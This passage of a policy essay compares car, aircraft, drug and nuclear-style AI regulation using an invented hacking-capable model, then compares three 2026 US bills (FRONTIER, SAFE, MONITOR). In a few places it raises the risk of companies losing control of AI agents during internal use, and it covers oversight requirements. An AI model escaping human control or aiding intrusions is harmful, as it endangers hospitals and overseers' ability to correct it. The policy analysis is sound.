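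Under the American system for cars, the company could train the model and use it internally without telling anyone. Before release, it would test the model against the government's standards, if any existed, and declare that it passed. After the hospital break-ins, the company would have to notify the regulator within five working days of concluding that the model was defective. It could switch the model off the same day. If it denied that there was a defect, a two-stage investigation on NHTSA's timetable could take 26 months.

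Aircraft rules would leave training alone too, but the two months of internal use would count as test flights. The company would need permission and have to keep the model on computers with no outside connection. A rule like the ban on paying passengers might stop engineers from using it on commercial work, including the next model. The company could object to that more than to needing a certificate. After certification and the break-ins, the regulator could ground every copy the company controlled, and an independent board would find out how the customer got through.

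Under drug rules, the company would send its early test results to the regulator and wait 30 days before letting employees use the model. It would then need approval to release it. An honest test would show that the model is dangerous, because it is best at finding flaws. The regulator could still approve it but restrict the hacking abilities to verified security teams. This makes the drug system the most likely of the four to prevent the break-ins, although the customer might still have gotten around the restriction.

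Nuclear-style rules start earliest, because the company would need a licence before training. To get one, it would have to vet its staff and show that it could protect the weights. These rules have the best chance of preventing the theft, but they do little to protect the hospitals. Material control governs who holds the weights, and a customer who sends questions over the internet never holds them. Unless the licence also set conditions on customers' use, the strictest of the four regimes might do nothing to prevent the first disaster.

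| | Cars | Aircraft | Drugs | Weapons-grade nuclear material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove what? | The state, that the model is defective | The company, that the model meets each rule | The company, that the model is safe enough for its approved uses | The company, that it can be trusted with the weights |
| When does the state first act? | After release | Before internal use | Before internal use | Before training |
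| Added delay (assumed) | Two weeks | Four months | Seven months | Six months |
| Remedy after the break-ins | Recall | Grounding and an independent investigation | Tighter restrictions or loss of approval | None, unless the licence covers customers' use |
| What remains possible after the theft? | Patching software at risk | Patching, and a public report on how the thief got in | Patching | Patching, and a search of registered data centers |

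The delays are assumptions. Aircraft-style certification is given four months, far less than the five to nine years a new airliner takes, because no AI model would still be worth selling after that long. The seven months for drugs are the 30-day wait plus a six-month priority review. The nuclear figure is for a company's first licence, and later models might take much less.

Epoch AI estimates that models with public weights trail closed ones in hacking ability by about seven months, so by the time a drug-style regulator approved the invented model, attackers might be able to download something similar for free. The review would still be useful if defenders could use the model in the meantime, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. If nobody could use it, defenders would lose that time as well as attackers.

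### After the weights are gone

Recall, grounding and withdrawal of approval all work through the company, so they don't affect the thief. A nuclear-style regulator could at least look for the chips the thief needs.

But the thief needs only a few chips to run one copy. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips would hold the model and 16 would leave some spare memory for running it. ControlAI's proposed data-center licence would start at around a hundred such chips. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which would have banned training this model, requires people to declare their chips only if they have more than 16. The thief could therefore run one copy without breaking these chip rules. Chip registers would mainly catch someone trying to run hundreds of copies at once, but they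 are still worth having because a large attack might need that many.

The company also still has its own copy of the model, so it can run it on the software that hospitals and power companies use, find the flaws the thief is likely to find, and help maintainers patch them first. None of the four regimes requires this, though it may be the most useful thing a law could order for a model that is good at hacking. The work would have to start on the day of the theft, because maintainers are slow to patch even when nobody is attacking them.

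The result would be worse if the theft happened during the two months of internal use. Under car rules, officials might never have heard of the model, and would then have to warn hospitals about abilities known only to the company and the thief.

### What the administration does in December 2026

The United States is formally close to the bottom of the scale, because President Trump's June order is voluntary and Congress hasn't passed a law that makes developers wait for approval. In practice, officials have already gotten developers to withdraw or delay models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that a bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalize what the administration already does.

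Because officials worry about hacking in particular, the company in the example would probably show them its model and wait for an answer. This process is close to drug approval, but without a published standard.

The administration has also moved towards supervising developers. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence only recommended outside assessors. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside assessors, so the deadline will probably affect other companies most.

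It isn't clear what would happen to a developer that missed it. No federal statute requires these auditors, so the pressure to comply presumably comes from the government's other powers and from companies' wish to stay on good terms with it. That may be enough for now, since a company that has seen a competitor lose a product to export controls will want to cooperate. But the next president could drop the requirement without Congress, and an auditor who found something alarming would have no law to cite.

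### From the Great American AI Act to three bills

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills on AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). One bipartisan House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). But most of the later argument over frontier AI grew out of a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June.

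Their Great American AI Act ran to 269 pages and covered subjects ranging from the workforce to international standards. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the act would have given CAISI, the government's AI testing center, a firm basis in law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and pass twice-yearly audits by an independent verification organization, a private body with a government licence. Smaller developers would only have had to publish a report with each release and report critical incidents within 15 days.

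The draft's most disputed part would also have stopped states from making many of their own AI rules for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts" (ArcaMax). Industry and labor groups had objections too, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

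On July 23, seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its part on frontier AI as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes that as fast for Congress on any subject. The bill would still block new state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting by frontier developers. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

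Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, this time without Obernolte, though the two are still talking. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of their SAFE AI Act, followed by a full draft on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act a day later. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

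### How the three bills compare

All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Schiff |
| Who tests? | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organizations |
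| Must models meet a federal safety standard? | No | Yes | They need federal approval |
| When can the government block a model? | In an emergency | In an emergency, or if it judges a model too dangerous to release | Whenever it withholds approval |
| What about internal use? | The emergency power extends to development | Tests come before internal use | The approval rule applies at release |
| Do stronger state laws survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
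| Nearest comparison | Cars, with compulsory audits | Aircraft, combined with bank supervision | Drugs |

FRONTIER is the lightest of the three. Under the July version, every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a large developer would also need an outside body to certify that it follows its own safety framework. Only the very largest developers would have to convince a licensed verifier that their safety practices are good enough.

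A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, to prevent the vague ones that California's law allows. A model could still be dangerous even if its company's framework met those requirements, so the July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or deployment of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Car regulators have no comparable power over a car that is still being designed.

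SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The models would have to meet government standards. CAISI could make a developer keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. Hashim thinks this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. It goes well beyond aircraft certification and would give legal force to some of what Amodei asked for in his five principles.

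SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face could have used such a rule against OpenAI. The hospitals in the invented case might not be able to use it, because a customer deliberately caused their losses.

MONITOR, a Senate proposal, would require a licence before release and rely on independent organizations for testing. It is fairly close to the FDA for algorithms that Andrew Tutt proposed ten years ago.

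### The invented model under the three bills

As introduced in July, FRONTIER covers models above 10^26 FLOP. If the revised bill keeps that number, it won't cover the invented model, however good the model is at hacking. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending. As the industry grows, this would exempt companies that pose little risk. But a power to lower the compute threshold would be much more useful as algorithms improve.

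A larger model, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, would be covered. Its developer would have to report the theft of its weights to the Commerce Department, because the July bill counts this as a critical safety incident. This requirement is stricter than California's law.

MONITOR's approval rule would apply after the two months of internal use. It could prevent the hospital break-ins, much as a drug regulator could, but a thief could steal the weights in the second month, before any decision about release.

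If SAFE covered the model, it would apply before any of this, when employees first wanted to use the model. Its weakness is that, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, most of the other rules would take effect only after 18 months. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP when the bill passes will take about 2 × 10^24 when the rules start. By then a much smaller company could train the same model, and the evaluators would be in the offices of companies working on far stronger models.

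None of the bills is likely to become law in its present form. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. The sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, and would then need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. An override would take many Republican votes, and Maloy is the only Republican who has formally backed any of the three bills.

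### Where words and powers differ

Schiff describes the gravest danger. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff 2026), he wrote that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind" for years, and that researchers were losing control of AI agents. But the main rule in his MONITOR bill, approval before release, suits a danger to public safety. Someone who fears that a company will lose control of a model should worry most about the months before release, when the company is using the model to build its successor. Schiff also praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in that essay. The SAFE draft, which would put government evaluators there, seems to address the fear of losing control more directly than MONITOR's approval rule does.

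SAFE's sponsors do the opposite and describe a strict bill in mild terms. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy says companies should show that "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Jacobs speaks of civil penalties, "targeted emergency authority" and public safety. The draft released two weeks later would let officials limit how quickly a company improves its models. That is stricter than the FAA-style regulation a reader might expect from the outline, since the FAA can't limit how quickly Boeing improves its planes. Mild words may help to attract Republicans, but companies and voters should judge the bill by the powers it grants.

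FRONTIER, the July bill, has uniform transparency rules but not uniform safety standards. Each developer writes its own framework above a federal minimum, and no federal standard specifies how safe the model itself must be. Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, nonetheless praised the bill's "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

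The administration differs from all of them in claiming less power than it uses, since it still calls its review of models voluntary.

### Capture

Some people expect AI companies to write the rules meant to restrain them. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER. He argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now, and that Anthropic's business interests had apparently outweighed its safety concerns. A month later, Amodei publicly asked for a power to block both training and release. Legislators who want to know what Anthropic supports should ask for its position on specific clauses of each bill.

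The verifiers could be captured too. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that even perfect rules would soon be out of date. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who answer for real-world results. Competition could make verifiers faster and more expert, but if developers choose and pay them, it could also reward whoever is easiest to satisfy, as it did with Enron's auditor. The government therefore has to be willing to revoke the licence of a verifier that cleared a bad model.

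SAFE avoids that problem by using government evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, government evaluators could be faster and more independent than a private industry that would have to start from nothing. The difficulty is finding and keeping the staff.

Officials can also misuse a veto. Under MONITOR, a handful of companies would depend on the Commerce Department for permission to sell their main product. Published standards and a right of appeal would give the companies some protection. Without these, Congress would make the secret process of summer 2026 permanent.

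### Delay

An understaffed regulator can unintentionally delay models or let them through by default. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a blueprint under which the government would test models before release but couldn't block them, and the testing requirement would lapse if CAISI missed its deadline. It concluded that the test would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. The 1938 drug law had the same weakness, and this blueprint would give the government even less power.

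FRONTIER has a similar problem with staffing. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, criticizes the July bill for creating the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions section and giving the office 180 days to write most of the rules. In that time, an Under Secretary would have to be appointed, hire experts, and decide what a good safety framework contains and who should get a verifier's licence. This matters because if the office isn't ready, the audits can't start, and developers will have no licensed verifier to hire.

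Congress could shorten the wait by giving CAISI money and staff now, before choosing which bill to pass. Carrying out any of the three would require people who can test a frontier model, and hiring them would be worthwhile even if every bill failed.

### Small developers

Obernolte's office argues that FRONTIER spares smaller companies because it covers only developers that invest heavily in AI research. This is true of the July version, under which a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model would have no obligations, and a small developer would be covered only if it trained a very large model.

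The June draft had the opposite fault: it spared some large companies. Its thresholds depended on revenue, and *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* points out that this left out well-funded laboratories that don't sell anything, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. FRONTIER's spending threshold would probably catch such a company. This matters because someone worried about internal deployment would especially want to inspect a laboratory that keeps its models to itself until they are superintelligent.

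Small developers have more reason to worry about MONITOR. If a company needs approval for each new model, a six-month wait could use up most of a start-up's money, while Google could rely on income from its other products. A bill could reduce this risk to start-ups by requiring approval only for models that exceed a published level of hacking or biological ability.

### Competition with China

David Sacks's objection, that Chinese models will soon have the same abilities, applies to all three bills. An American regulator can keep the invented model off the market, but it can't stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights of a similar one six months later. Hospitals would then face the same attacks, and their defenses might be weaker if American security firms had also been waiting for approval.

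The objection is strongest against long reviews of abilities that others will soon have. It is weaker against testing for loss of control, because an American developer that loses control of its model does harm whatever China is doing. Its strength also depends on the length of the delay. A two-week check would use up little of a six-month lead, but SAFE's limits on capability growth could use up all of it if officials set them without watching foreign laboratories.

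Security rules are different because they help the United States compete. Someone who steals the hypothetical model gets the results of three months of training on 10,000 chips, and of the research behind it, without doing either. A Chinese laboratory that can't buy enough advanced chips would gain more from that theft than from almost any delay in an American release. People who want the United States to stay ahead of China therefore have good reason to support at least one nuclear-style rule, the duty to guard the model's weights from the first day of training.
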